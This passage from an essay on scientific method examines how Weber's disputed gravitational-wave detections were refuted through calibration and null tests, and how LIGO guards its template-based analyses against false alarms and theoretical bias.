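The threshold makes sense given the noise. Larger random jumps in their bar were rarer, with a frequency proportional to exp(−*E*/30) for a jump of *E* kelvins. The chance that noise exceeded 537 K in any one interval was therefore about 1.7 in 100 million. A nine-day run contained about 32 million intervals, so noise alone should have crossed the threshold about once every two runs. If 600 K pulses had been arriving three times a day, the bar should have registered about 16 of them per run.

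Other groups also found nothing.

| Laboratory | Detector | Length of run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, first bar | one bar, 118 kg | 9 days | at most one jump above 537 K |
| IBM, second bar | one bar, 480 kg | 27 days | one jump well above the noise |
| Bell Labs | one bar, about 3,600 kg | 3 months | no signals |
| Moscow State University | two bars, about 1,300 kg | 20 days | no events |
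| University of Glasgow | two bars, a third of Weber's mass | 6 months with both running | no correlation between the bars |

Levine said one bar was enough for a negative result. If the IBM bar had registered a signal, he and Garwin would have needed a second bar to rule out earthquakes and vibrations in the building.

Weber replied that his pulses might be too weak for his critics to see individually. From its calibration, his group estimated that its pair of bars would catch 20 per cent of pulses with an energy of *kT*, 5 per cent of those with *kT*/10 and 1 per cent of those with *kT*/60. Seven coincidences a day could then mean 35 pulses a day of *kT* or 700 of *kT*/60. The energy a pulse gives a bar is also roughly proportional to the bar's mass, so a *kT* pulse in Weber's bar would have given the lighter first IBM bar only about 30 K, no more than its noise.

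The nine-day run therefore ruled out a few large pulses a day, but there could still have been many small ones. J. Anthony Tyson's detector at Bell Labs was much better at finding weak pulses because it could register a rise of *kT*/4 within a second. Weber accepted that there might not be enough pulses above that size to explain his results from 1969 and 1970, but said many of the pulses could have been smaller.

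Tyson's bar was tuned to 710 cycles a second, so Weber's defenders could also have supposed that the waves occurred only near 1660. But Weber had reported events at a similar rate from an aluminium disc tuned to 1030, which made that explanation hard to defend.

### Errors in the Maryland analysis

Garwin attacked Weber's results at a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1974. David Douglass, a University of Rochester physicist who had built his own detector, sat in the front row with Weber. Douglass later told Inside Science that Garwin offered to sit down if either of them would stand up and admit the error, but neither did. Garwin set out his case again that December in a letter to Physics Today, *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, which appeared with Weber's reply.

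Douglass had found a mistake in Weber's computer program. The program read the data in blocks of 1,000 intervals. If one bar's signal crossed the threshold in the first or last interval of a block, the program matched that crossing with the next one in the other bar, whenever it came, and counted a coincidence. The mistake affected two intervals in every 1,000, so at 4,000 crossings a day it could produce about eight false coincidences a day. Weber's group had reported about seven a day.

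In their 1973 paper, Weber and colleagues had warned of a very similar fault, in which a defective recorder might write false signals at the beginning or end of a data block. They searched for such effects and found none. They looked in the right part of the data but suspected the recorder instead of the program. The time-shifted counts did not reveal the program's error either, because they are a fair comparison only if the program treats shifted and unshifted lists alike.

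Garwin wrote that the error had created nearly all the coincidences on one four-day tape. Weber admitted the error but disputed its importance. He said the tape still gave eight coincidences a day after his group fixed the program and made "all other known corrections", which he did not list. A year later, in Physics Today's *More on gravity waves*, he wrote that three independent scientists had checked the calculation and that the excess was 5.7 standard deviations. The letters do not resolve this disagreement, though the arithmetic above shows that the fault was large enough to explain the original excess.

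A mistake about clocks is harder to explain away. Weber had reported at conferences an excess of 2.6 standard deviations between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester, at a delay of 1.2 seconds that roughly matched a known difference between the clocks. But one laboratory had recorded its times in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time, so the matching jumps were four hours and 1.2 seconds apart. Weber's group had accidentally run a null test and found a signal in it.

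An excess of that size should occur by chance about once in 200 tries, or about once in 11 searches if the searcher looks at twenty delays. This failure shows that Weber was ready to treat an excess as real when chance could easily have produced it, though one failure doesn't prove that the method always finds signals in noise. Weber replied that he had never claimed a positive result from this pair of detectors, and that a corrected analysis gave an even larger excess.

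Garwin also suspected that Weber was choosing his thresholds to get the largest excess. He reported that Weber had told the Cambridge meeting that when no excess appeared, "we try harder." Weber said Garwin had misreported him. Levine used a computer to show that choosing thresholds this way could produce an excess from random numbers. He generated two streams of random numbers, divided them into 40 segments and tried three thresholds for each stream, which gave nine combinations. For each segment he kept the combination with the most coincidences at zero delay. The total was 258 above the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of six standard deviations.

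Each choice added only about six coincidences, roughly one standard deviation for a single segment. Because every choice raised the count, the total gain over 40 segments was 40 times as large. Random fluctuations partly cancel, so they grew only by the square root of 40, or about 6.3. Dividing 40 by 6.3 gives the six standard deviations. Levine had shown that selection could produce an effect as large as Weber's, but not that Weber had selected his data this way.

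The remaining criticism was about the shape of the peak. Weber's electronics had a filter that responded slowly, so a jolt to a bar could cross the threshold somewhat early or late. In Levine's simulation the coincidences spread over several neighbouring intervals, but in Weber's data nearly all of them fell in one. Garwin concluded that gravitational waves could not have produced the peak. This argument depends on how the electronics respond to any jolt and requires very little theory of gravitational waves.

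### Pushing a bar with a known force

Levine and Garwin calibrated their detector with a metal plate fixed 1.7 millimetres from one end of the bar. A voltage between the plate and the bar pulls them together. They could add a small amount of energy to the bar by switching the voltage in time with the bar's vibration for a few cycles. The force grows with the square of the voltage, and the energy with the square of the force, so doubling the voltage gives sixteen times the energy. They could calculate the energy from the size of the plate, the gap, the voltage and the mass of the bar, using physics that nobody in the dispute questioned.

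About once a day they added a pulse like this, and the computer processed it with the ordinary data. In one check they introduced 100 pulses at random times, each with three times the bar's average thermal energy, and the usual program found 98. These pulses tested the whole system at once, from the bar to the final list of events.

Levine and Garwin also ran the recording equipment for several days with a signal generator in place of the bar. The equipment recorded about one large jump a day, caused by a timing fault that sometimes swapped two channels. Weber's 311 coincidences in seven months amount to about one and a half a day, so a seemingly minor fault could have produced a very misleading result in a single-bar experiment.

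Weber's group calibrated their bars in a similar way. By this measure, the critics' detectors were at least as sensitive as Weber's, so he had to explain why the critics found nothing. His explanation involved the method each side used to turn the bar's vibration into a list of events.

### Two ways to measure a jump

A bar's vibration has a size and a phase, which is the bar's position in its cycle. A point on a graph can represent both, with its distance from the centre showing the size and its direction showing the phase. Thermal motion makes the point wander slowly, and a sudden push makes it jump.

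Weber's critics used the linear algorithm, which measures the length of the point's jump in any direction. Weber preferred a non-linear algorithm, which measures only the change in the bar's energy. Because the energy depends on the point's distance from the centre, this algorithm responds little when the point moves sideways.

| Point before the push | Direction of the jump | Point after | Linear: jump squared | Non-linear: change in distance squared |
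|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | outwards | (12, 0) | 4 | 44 |
| (10, 0) | sideways | (10, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (10, 0) | inwards | (8, 0) | 4 | −36 |
| (2, 0) | outwards | (4, 0) | 4 | 12 |

The linear algorithm always produces the same output for the same push, but the non-linear algorithm's output also depends on how the bar was already moving when the push arrived, so it can exaggerate a small push or nearly miss a large one.

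The linear algorithm did better on the calibration pulses, and Weber agreed that it was better for short pulses. Weber and colleagues published low but nonzero detection rates for their own pulses, so Franklin overstates the case when he says that neither Weber nor his critics could detect the calibration pulses with Weber's method.

Weber, however, had run both algorithms on the same data for two and a half months, and the non-linear one had found more events. He argued that if it was worse at finding short pulses but better at finding gravitational waves, then gravitational waves were not short pulses. His student Gustave Rydbeck suggested that they lasted longer and swept through a range of frequencies. Such a signal would move the point in a spiral, in most cases taking it some way towards or away from the centre.

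This was plausible. Weber and a colleague had already calculated how a bar would respond to a collapsing star or a pair of stars spiralling together, and the response looked quite different from that to a single sudden push. Logan had warned in 1973 that comparisons of sensitivity could depend on the kind of signal assumed.

But Weber's evidence for longer waves depended on his extra events being gravitational waves. If they came from noise or from choices in the analysis, finding more of them with one algorithm was not evidence about gravitational waves. Weber also argued that the non-linear algorithm could count one strong pulse several times while the bar went on ringing. Levine answered that it would do the same with noise, so the signal would not stand out any better. Drever looked for longer pulses in his own data and found none.

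### Collins on why calibration worked

Harry Collins interviewed physicists in the field during the dispute. When he asked how they decided which experiments to trust, they mentioned the experimenter's reputation, the size of the laboratory, whether it belonged to a company or a university, and even nationality. He concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish which results were valid. As Feiten suggests, this inference is weak, because people may mention such things even when they also have good scientific reasons for trusting an experiment.

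Collins's stronger argument is that using an electrostatic pulse to compare detectors assumes that the pulse affects a bar in nearly the same way as a gravitational wave. In most laboratories nobody would question an assumption like that. But here the properties of the waves were part of the dispute, and nobody could check the assumption without a detector that both sides trusted.

One researcher did question it, arguing that a pulse pushes one end of a bar while a wave acts on the whole bar. He tried to calibrate his own detector with the changing gravitational pull of a small rotating bar. Weber and Joel Sinsky had done something similar in the 1960s by making an aluminium cylinder vibrate almost to breaking point near a detector. In a note on his chapter, Collins says that Weber could have rejected even these methods. A detector close to a moving mass responds to the mass's ordinary gravitational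 attraction, not to a wave that has travelled through space.

Collins thinks Weber weakened his position by accepting electrostatic calibration, and could have defended his claim for longer if he had refused. Calibration helped to end the dispute by restricting the interpretations people would consider. Without that restriction, physicists could have treated the negative results as discoveries about the waves. For example, if detectors at other frequencies found nothing, physicists could have suggested that the waves might exist only near Weber's frequency. Collins therefore saw deciding whether the waves existed as part of the same decision as deciding what they were like.

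He also thinks the negative results were not enough without somebody to argue the case. Several groups had published them, but a forceful attack by one scientist, whom he calls Q, brought the others together. A member of Q's group told him that an ordinary paper reporting no detection would have "sunk without trace".

### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin answered Collins in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994), arguing that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results without already knowing whether gravitational waves were arriving. According to Perovic's *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (2017), Collins thinks an agreement essentially external to the experiment stops the regress, while Franklin thinks calibration is a reasonable way to validate results independently of how people interpret them.

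Besides calibration, Franklin relies on the critics' other checks. They exchanged data and programs and checked one another's results. They also analysed their own data with Weber's preferred algorithm and still found nothing. In *Selectivity and the Production of Experimental Results* (1998), Franklin treats this as a general test. A real effect should survive reasonable changes in the analysis, and a negative result is more convincing if it survives them too. He also cites the problems in Weber's own work, including the programming error and the coincidences between records made four hours apart.

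In a response published the same year, Collins says Franklin seems to attribute to him two claims he did not make: that Weber's critics behaved irrationally and that nobody can replicate an experiment. So both men can accept that the critics were reasonable. They disagree about whether the experiments and the reasoning about them were enough to end the dispute, or whether physicists also had to agree to stop considering certain possibilities.

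### What the pulses could settle

Without calibration, Weber could have blamed a negative result on almost any part of a rival's apparatus. In December 1974, more than a year after Levine and Garwin had published their first calibration results, Weber still complained that the IBM bar was too light and that Garwin had not controlled its temperature. But calibration had already dealt with most such complaints, because the pulses went through the same bar, electronics and program as a wave would. Levine also calculated that, over four hours of data, the uncontrolled temperature added only 0.04 K to a noise level of about 18 K. The main remaining question was whether a gravitational wave would resemble the calibration pulses.

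The objection about pushing one end of the bar is weaker than the one about the signal's timing, because the detectors measured only the bar's main lengthwise vibration, which rings in the same way however it starts. Calibrating with short pulses, however many, shows little about how well a detector would find a long signal that changes in frequency. Collins is right about this, and his point applies to any instrument calibrated with something other than its target.

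He gives too little weight to what Weber would have lost by rejecting the calibration pulses. Weber and colleagues had used them to estimate what fraction of waves their own bars would detect. Without those estimates, Weber could not have answered the IBM result, because his reply depended on his bars detecting a small share of many weak gravitational-wave pulses.

The best negative evidence also depended less on the surrogate than Collins's argument suggests. A collaboration between Munich and Frascati built detectors as similar to Weber's as possible and analysed the data with both kinds of algorithm. Two nearly identical detectors should respond to gravitational waves in nearly the same way, whatever shape the waves have. Calibration pulses can show that the two are equally sensitive even if the pulses don't resemble the waves. Weber claimed in 1974 that this group had found a significant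 number of coincidences. But in their 1978 final report, Peter Kafka and Lise Schnupp wrote that there was not "the slightest hint" of anything affecting both detectors at once, and that Weber's events should have been even clearer in their data than in his.

A defender of Weber could have rejected this result only by saying that the copy had some hidden fault or that the waves had stopped. Both are possible, so Collins is right that the experiments did not logically force anyone to give up Weber's claim. But there was no evidence for either explanation, and Weber's analysis had several demonstrated faults. Franklin therefore has the better case on whether physicists had good scientific grounds for rejecting the claim.

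Franklin's account fits less well with what happened next. In 1976 Weber and his colleagues published a detailed answer to the charge that he had chosen his thresholds to favour his result. They analysed nine days of data at a range of thresholds and found more coincidences than expected by chance at each one. The excess was 2.1 standard deviations at the threshold where about 10,000 coincidences were expected by chance, 3.0 where 1,069 were expected, and 3.0 where 62 were expected. Franklin found that nobody tried to answer this analysis. He thinks checking it may have required another physicist to reanalyse Weber's data.

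*Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) looks for common ground between Collins and Franklin by treating a scientist's credibility as a kind of evidence. This helps to explain the silence. By 1976 other physicists had good reason to think that Weber's methods could report signals that weren't there, so another positive report from the same group could do little to change their minds. Their distrust was a sensible reason to spend their time on better detectors, but it did not show what was wrong with the 1976 analysis.

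## Keeping the analysis from finding what it expects: LIGO

Weber's critics had to show that their detectors would have caught a gravitational wave. Physicists at the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) wanted to report one, and the most sensitive way to find it was to search the data for the signals that general relativity predicts. This search might pick out noise that happened to have the right shape. It might also make a wave that departed from the theory appear to agree with it.

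LIGO has two detectors, at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, about 3,000 kilometres apart. Its members analyse data from both together with data from Virgo, a similar detector near Pisa.

### Measuring a wave with light

Each detector is an L-shaped interferometer with arms 4 kilometres long. A beam splitter sends half of a laser beam down each arm, mirrors at the far ends reflect it back, and the two halves meet again. If the arms change length by different amounts, the returning light waves shift relative to each other and the brightness at the output changes. A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm while it squeezes the other, then does the reverse.

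Physicists describe the size of a gravitational wave by its strain, the difference in the arms' lengths divided by the length of an arm. *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger* (Abbott and colleagues, 2016) reports a peak strain of 1.0 × 10⁻²¹ for the first wave LIGO detected. Over 4 kilometres that is 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about a fiftieth of the random thermal motion at the ends of Weber's bars. Extra mirrors keep the light circulating in each arm, which multiplies the wave's effect on the light by 300. The main mirrors weigh 40 kilograms each and hang from four-stage pendulums on platforms that counteract vibration. The pendulums and platforms together reduce ground motion above 10 cycles a second by a factor of more than ten billion.

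To calibrate a detector, physicists push one of its mirrors with a second laser. Reflected light exerts a force equal to twice its power divided by the speed of light. Varying the power by a hundredth of a watt at 100 cycles a second moves a 40-kilogram mirror by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, roughly the size of that first wave's effect. The calculation depends only on light pressure and Newton's laws of motion. In 2015 the calibration was uncertain by less than 10 per cent in size and 10 degrees in phase. The team checked it against two other methods, one based on the main laser's wavelength and the other on a radio-frequency oscillator.

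Collins's objection to short calibration pulses is less of a problem for LIGO, because its calibration laser can push a mirror through the whole pattern of motion predicted for two merging black holes. Physicists still have to assume that a gravitational wave changes the arms' lengths in the same way as the laser's push, and no calibration can show which patterns real waves have.

### Sliding a template along the data

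Most gravitational-wave signals are too weak to see in the raw data. Matched filtering finds them by comparing the data with a template, here the signal that general relativity predicts for a particular pair of objects spiralling together. A computer lines the template up with a stretch of data, multiplies the two point by point and adds the products, then shifts the template slightly and repeats the calculation. The products mostly cancel unless the data contain the template's pattern, in which case they add up because peaks line up with peaks and troughs with troughs.

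Suppose a template alternates between +1 and −1 over 400 readings, and the data contain the same pattern at half the size of the typical noise. The signal adds 400 × 0.5 = 200 to the sum. The noise adds about √400 = 20, because its ups and downs partly cancel. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore 10, even though the signal is too weak to see in a single reading. If the template is half a cycle out of step for the last quarter of its length, the signal adds 150 − 50 = 100 and the ratio falls to 5. The real filter also gives more weight to frequencies where the detector is less noisy.

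Nobody knows the masses of the objects in advance, so the 2015 search used about 250,000 templates. A burst of noise can produce a high signal-to-noise ratio if it has a lot of power in one part of a template, so the search also checked whether each band of frequencies contributed its expected share. If the mismatch was twice the value expected for a true signal, the program reduced a ratio of 10 to about 7.8. Both detectors then had to respond to the same template within 15 milliseconds of each other. A wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between them, and the other 5 allow for timing errors.

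These templates bring back something like the experimenter's regress. The search is best at finding waves that agree with general relativity, and physicists then use general relativity to work out what produced them. Most of LIGO's safeguards deal with noise, which will sometimes match one of the many templates by chance. But a real wave that departs from the theory might also match a template well enough to count as a detection, and physicists might then mistake it for a wave that agrees with the theory.

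### Safeguards against false alarms

To rule out the kind of threshold selection that Levine had simulated, LIGO's analysts tune a search on artificial signals and time-shifted data, which reveal nothing about the real coincidences. They look at the result, a step they call opening the box, only after they have fixed the settings.

*Estimating false alarms from time-shifted data.* Nobody can shield a detector from gravitational waves to record pure noise, so the 2015 template search used Weber's method. About ten million time shifts turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 608,000 years of chance coincidences. The method works even if the noise contains sudden bursts and changes over time, but it assumes that noise at Hanford is independent of noise at Livingston.

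A separate program searches without relativistic templates, looking instead for extra power that appears in both detectors at nearly the same time with a consistent shape. This search cannot impose the predicted shape on the data, though it can miss a weak merger that a template would find.

In a *blind injection*, a few members of the collaboration may secretly move the mirrors to imitate a wave, and the analysts must finish their work before learning whether this happened. A LIGO talk (2017) presents this as a guard against confirmation bias. Because the analysts didn't know whether a promising signal was real, those who hoped for a Nobel Prize had a reason to doubt it, and those inclined to dismiss it as a fake had a reason to take it seriously.

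### The Big Dog

On 16 September 2010 the scientists on duty saw a strong signal within about a minute of its arrival. According to LIGO's account, the frequency swept upwards, as it should when two very dense objects spiral together. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog. The scientists asked for several robotic telescopes and the Swift space telescope to look for an afterglow.

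Everyone knew the event might be a blind injection, but they treated it as real. They looked for an instrumental fault that could have affected both sites and found no plausible one. By the template search's estimate, noise would produce such a coincidence once in 7,000 years. The event was much less significant in the search without templates. According to ICRR (2011), a set of seminar slides from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Cosmic Ray Research, that search gave a rate of once in 3.27 years, short of the 8 years required for a detection. The slides also report that the telescopes found no afterglow.

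The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the discovery, an independent committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011 about 300 of them met in Arcadia, California, with another 100 on video, and learned when the envelope was opened that the Big Dog was a fake.

The analysts had found the injection at the right time but thought two black holes had merged, whereas the injection team had meant to simulate a neutron star and a black hole merging in a different part of the sky. Within hours they traced both errors to the injection software, which had used an outdated formula for the wave and reversed the signal's sign in one detector. Once they allowed for these mistakes, they recovered the right source.

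The episode is good evidence that the team could find a signal of the expected kind and judge it without knowing whether it was injected. It also accidentally showed how templates can mislead. Because of the outdated formula, the injected wave differed from the analysts' templates, but one template still matched it well enough to give a confident detection with the wrong masses. The analysts discovered this only because somebody could tell them what had been injected.

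### The detection of 14 September 2015

At 09:50:45 UTC on 14 September 2015, both LIGO detectors recorded a signal that physicists named GW150914. The search without templates found it first and reported it within three minutes. In LIGO's *New Territory*, a member of the collaboration recalls assuming that the injection team had run a test without warning anyone. According to LIGO's report on the state of the detectors, the team soon established that nobody had deliberately injected the signal.

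The signal's frequency rose from 35 to 250 cycles a second in about a fifth of a second. The signal reached Livingston 6.9 milliseconds before Hanford, and its combined signal-to-noise ratio in the template search was 24.

| Search | Years of time-shifted data | Chance events as strong | Classes | False-alarm rate | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no templates | 67,400 | none | 3 | below 1 in 22,500 years | above 4.6σ |
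| no templates, simpler classes | 67,400 | 4 | 2 | 1 in 8,400 years | 4.4σ |
| relativistic templates | 608,000 | none | 3 | below 1 in 203,000 years | above 5.1σ |

Each search sorted candidates into classes and compared each candidate only with noise in its own class. Three classes give noise three chances to produce a strong candidate, so the template search divided its 608,000 years of background data by three, which gave a false alarm rate of less than one in 203,000 years. Over a 16-day run, the probability of noise producing such a strong candidate is therefore less than 2 in 10 million, or 5.1 standard deviations.

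Because the first alert came so quickly, physicists knew about the signal before they finished the main analysis. A reader might suspect them of choosing event classes to suit it. The middle row of the table shows the search without a separate class for events with a rising frequency, and the signal is still very unlikely to be noise.

*GW150914* (2016), the companion paper on the template search, reports that another program calculated a false-alarm probability of 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. The collaborations quoted the weaker limit instead because that program assumed that noise was equally likely to set off any template within a group. With about three times as much data, *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) lowered the limit to one false alarm in about 1.7 million years.

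Physicists also have direct evidence that the templates did not create the signal's shape. They reconstructed the wave once from relativistic templates and once by adding up simple wavelets, without any model of the source. The two reconstructions overlapped by 94 per cent. Microphones, magnetometers and other sensors at the sites recorded no disturbance that could account for more than 6 per cent of the signal.

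Identifying the source required more theory. The rate at which the frequency rose implied a total mass of at least 70 Suns, before correcting for the expansion of the universe. When the signal peaked, the objects were circling each other 75 times a second, which would put two point masses with that total only about 350 kilometres apart. Black holes are the only known objects heavy and small enough. The full templates gave masses of 36 and 29 Suns before the merger and 62 after it. The waves carried off the missing 3.

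### The Copenhagen objection

Time-shifting understates the false-alarm rate if noise tends to reach one detector a few milliseconds after the other, because the shift breaks that connection. In 2017 a group based at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen reported signs of such a connection. Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues (2017), in *On the time lags of the LIGO signals*, subtracted LIGO's published template from the data and compared what was left at the two sites. These residuals should have been unrelated. But when the group shifted one record by about 7 milliseconds, the signal's own delay, the correlation was −0.88. With the signal still in the data it was −0.96. (The values are negative because the detectors' orientations turn the signal upside down at one site.)

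They found similar correlations for two later detections. They also found that the steady tones LIGO adds near 35 cycles a second for calibration lined up best at the same 7-millisecond delay. They agreed that the signal stood out clearly from the noise, but objected that the delay might not be unique to the signal, and so might not show that the same wave had passed both detectors.

A slightly wrong template would also produce this correlation, because subtracting it leaves a little of the wave in both records, separated by the wave's delay between the sites. Backreaction's *Penrose claims LIGO noise is evidence* (2017), a post on a physics blog, remarked that the correlation would mainly indicate sloppy extraction of the signal. *Extraction of black hole coalescence waveforms from noisy data* (Green and Moffat, 2017) showed mathematically that such an error produces a peak in the correlation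 at the signal's delay even if the noise at the two sites is independent.

Nielsen, Nitz and colleagues tested this explanation in *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914* (2018). LIGO had adjusted the published template by eye to illustrate a figure. When Nielsen and colleagues instead used a template fitted statistically to the data, the size of the correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.37. They calculated how often noise alone would produce a correlation at least as large, using simulated noise and real data from just before and after the event. The probability was about 0.001 for the illustrative template and about 0.4 for the fitted one. LIGO and Virgo accepted in *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (2019) that the original subtraction had been imperfect. In a different test, *Tests of General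 Relativity with the Binary Black Hole Signals* (2019) compared the residuals with 200 stretches of ordinary noise and found that 46 per cent of those stretches had at least as much power common to both detectors as the residuals did.

In *Noise residuals for GW150914 using maximum likelihood and numerical relativity templates* (2019), the Copenhagen physicists Jackson, Liu and Naselsky still objected. The fitted template, they said, included a black hole spinning at 0.977 of the maximum possible rate, while most of the other good fits had low spins. When they matched that template to the data using their own method, 60 per cent of the correlation returned. They also pointed to a correlation of 0.60 shortly before the main signal, where every template is close to zero.

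The complaint about spin is weak, because different masses and spins can produce almost the same wave. Jackson and colleagues themselves compare two versions of the fitted template whose parameters differ by up to 200 per cent, and find the waves nearly identical. The earlier correlation is a stronger objection, because no template can remove it. But the group found it by moving a short window along the record, which created many opportunities for a chance match.

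None of this comes close to explaining the signal as noise. Correlated noise would have had to produce strong bursts of the same shape at both sites, and the next strongest event in those 16 days was one that noise should produce once every 2.3 years. But the Copenhagen group had tested an assumption behind the false-alarm rate, and its work led others to examine the subtraction more carefully. In August 2017 its members went through both sides' programs with LIGO scientists, line by line where necessary. Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues still called the claims of discovery "interesting but premature" afterwards, in *Comments on recent developments regarding our paper* (2017). They wanted LIGO to establish the signals' shapes without templates before comparing them with any theory.

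### Gamma rays and light from the same event

On 17 August 2017, LIGO and Virgo detected a gravitational wave from two merging neutron stars. About 1.7 seconds after the merger, the Fermi satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays from the same part of the sky. Within a day, astronomers found a new point of light there, in a galaxy about 130 million light years away.

Hanford and Livingston have the same design, and analysts process their data with the same software. Gamma-ray detectors and optical telescopes share neither the design nor the software. A fault in LIGO's mirrors or templates could not trigger a gamma-ray detector or make a new light appear in a galaxy, so the agreement between LIGO and these instruments was far stronger evidence than another coincidence between the two LIGO sites would have been.

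The light also provided a rough check on a result that depended on the templates. Analysts estimate the distance to a merger from the strength of the wave, which requires using relativity to calculate how strong a wave the source emits. The colour of the galaxy's light shows how fast the galaxy is moving away. Dividing that speed by the distance gives the universe's expansion rate. The answer was 70 kilometres a second per megaparsec (3.26 million light years), with a range of 62 to 82, which includes the values astronomers had found by other methods.

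The arrival times were a more direct test of relativity, which predicts that gravitational waves travel at the speed of light. After 130 million years of travel, the gamma rays arrived within two seconds of the wave, so the two speeds differ by less than about one part in 10¹⁵, unless a delay at the source hid a larger difference. This result depends little on the detailed shape of the templates. But most of LIGO's signals come from pairs of black holes, which are not expected to give off light, so there is usually nothing to compare with the wave.

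### Testing relativity with relativistic templates

The philosopher Lydia Patton (2020) addresses the remaining problem with the templates through the work of the physicists Nicolás Yunes and Frans Pretorius, who asked in 2009 whether LIGO's searches assume that general relativity describes their sources correctly. They distinguished errors in calculating the theory's predictions from a failure of the theory itself, which they called fundamental theoretical bias.

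One of their examples supposes that gravity near a black hole departs from relativity in a way that weakens an effect of the hole's rotation. The waves would then look like those from a more slowly spinning black hole that obeys relativity. Analysts would get a good fit but too low a spin, with no sign that anything was wrong. The Big Dog's outdated formula had misled them in a similar way, but that signal was planted, so they could compare their results with the values used to create it, which they can't do for a real black hole.

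The philosopher Jamee Elder thinks the usual remedies are also unavailable. Nobody can arrange a merger with known masses, and the waves are the only evidence about the last moments of two black holes, when gravity is strong and speeds are high. Earlier tests of relativity did not cover those conditions. Doboszewski and Elder accept that simulations based on relativity let physicists extract more from the data, but also make the observations more theory-laden.

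Yunes and Pretorius responded by giving the templates adjustable departures from relativity. Physicists can write the timing of the wave from two objects spiraling together as a series of terms, and relativity fixes the size of each term once the masses and spins are known. An adjustable template multiplies one of these sizes by (1 + δ). Relativity requires δ = 0, but physicists estimate δ from the data along with the masses and spins. If relativity is wrong in a way that this term can represent, the best-fitting value of δ should differ from zero.

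Another test uses only standard templates. Analysts estimate the mass and spin of the final black hole from the early part of the signal, then again from the late part. Both estimates assume relativity, but they could still disagree, which would count against that assumption. Millikan's oil-drop measurements could likewise have contradicted his assumption about electric charge.

Elder reads these tests as checks on specific ways the templates might bias the results, not as tests of relativity as a whole. She is right that a departure from relativity would pass them all if it looked exactly like a change in mass or spin. But it would have to match the same masses and spins at every stage of the merger, and each additional test makes that harder. Passing the tests is therefore evidence for relativity, and the strength of that evidence depends on how precisely the detectors can measure each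 stage.

### The strongest signals so far

The most precise tests on a single event come from GW250114, which LIGO detected on 14 January 2025 with a signal-to-noise ratio of 76, about three times that of the first detection. It came from two black holes of about 33 solar masses each. In June 2026, Lea (2026) still described it as the loudest signal in *Black hole's 'point of no escape' studied with the loudest gravitational waves*.

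After such a merger, the new black hole rings like a struck bell, in several tones that die away within milliseconds. In relativity, the black hole's mass and spin fix the frequency and decay rate of every tone. Physicists can work out the mass and spin from one tone, then check whether another tone is consistent with those values. *Black Hole Spectroscopy and Tests of General Relativity with GW250114* (2025) reports this and other tests. Each range in the table contains 90 per cent of the probability.

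| Quantity tested | Value if relativity is right | Result for GW250114 |
|---|---|---|
| δ for the leading term in the wave's timing | 0 | −0.03 to 0.03 |
| fractional difference between early and late estimates of the final mass | 0 | −0.04 to 0.09 |
| fractional difference between early and late estimates of the final spin | 0 | −0.12 to 0.10 |
| fractional departure in the main tone's frequency | 0 | 0.00 to 0.04 |
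| departure in the frequency of a faster-fading tone (logarithm of the ratio) | 0 | −0.21 to 0.38 |

The tests depend on theory to different degrees. The result for the main tone is among the most precise, but its template is built on the assumption that relativity is correct up to the merger. In a less restrictive test, the team fitted two fading tones and estimated both frequencies and both rates of fading from the data. The results broadly matched what relativity predicts for a black hole of the mass and spin inferred from the whole signal. The team still used a relativistic template to determine when the signal had peaked.

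Late in the work, the collaborations discovered an error in a widely used analysis program that made some results look too precise. They corrected several of the tests and expected the effect on the others to be small. Using different templates would not have protected them from this error, because the same program compared every template with the data.

In 2026 LIGO, Virgo and the Japanese detector KAGRA published three papers that test relativity on 91 signals from their fourth catalogue. The first *GWTC-4.0* paper (2026) reports no evidence of a departure from relativity in four general tests. The second *GWTC-4.0* paper (2026) uses eight tests that allow adjustable departures from relativity, and it tightens the earlier limits. The third *GWTC-4.0* paper (2026) covers seven tests of what remains after a merger. Two of these look for any extra power common to the detectors after the ringing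 has stopped, so they do not require a prediction of the signal's shape.

In one analysis of the ringing, relativity's prediction fell in the tails of the combined result. The collaborations suggest that chance variation among a limited number of signals may partly explain this. One mild disagreement is not surprising among the 19 tests in the three papers, and the main tone of GW250114 shows no such disagreement.

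The next catalogue, GWTC-5, has given physicists more signals to test. *A Catalog-Wide Study of Gravitational-Wave Residuals in GWTC-4 and GWTC-5* (2026) subtracts the best-fitting template from each sufficiently strong signal in both catalogues and checks whether what remains looks like noise. Physicists can run this test without specifying beforehand how relativity might fail, but it cannot detect a failure if a template with the wrong masses matches the failure's effect on the signal.

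## Running the analysis on noise: methods that return their own assumptions

Chadwick ran a null test when he secretly kept particles from reaching the screen in Pettersson's laboratory, and LIGO's analysts ran one with time-shifted data. People can run a null test on almost any instrument or analysis.

Even people who disagree about what the target is like expect a good instrument to report nothing when the target is absent. When they have arranged for it to be absent, they know the right answer without relying on the instrument, so they avoid Collins's regress.

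Passing a null test proves less than failing one, because a detector with a broken wire passes every time. Physicists therefore still need calibration to show that an instrument would detect a real signal. The empty run also has to resemble the real one, with the same noise and settings. Anyone who takes the readings must not know which run is empty.

### A spectrum without a prism

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy in France, announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays after the city. He detected them by eye in a dark room, where a faint spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint seemed to brighten slightly when the rays fell on it. Dozens of other scientists, most of them French, reported the same effect. Many elsewhere saw nothing, but Blondlot's supporters could reply that these observers' eyes were not sensitive enough.

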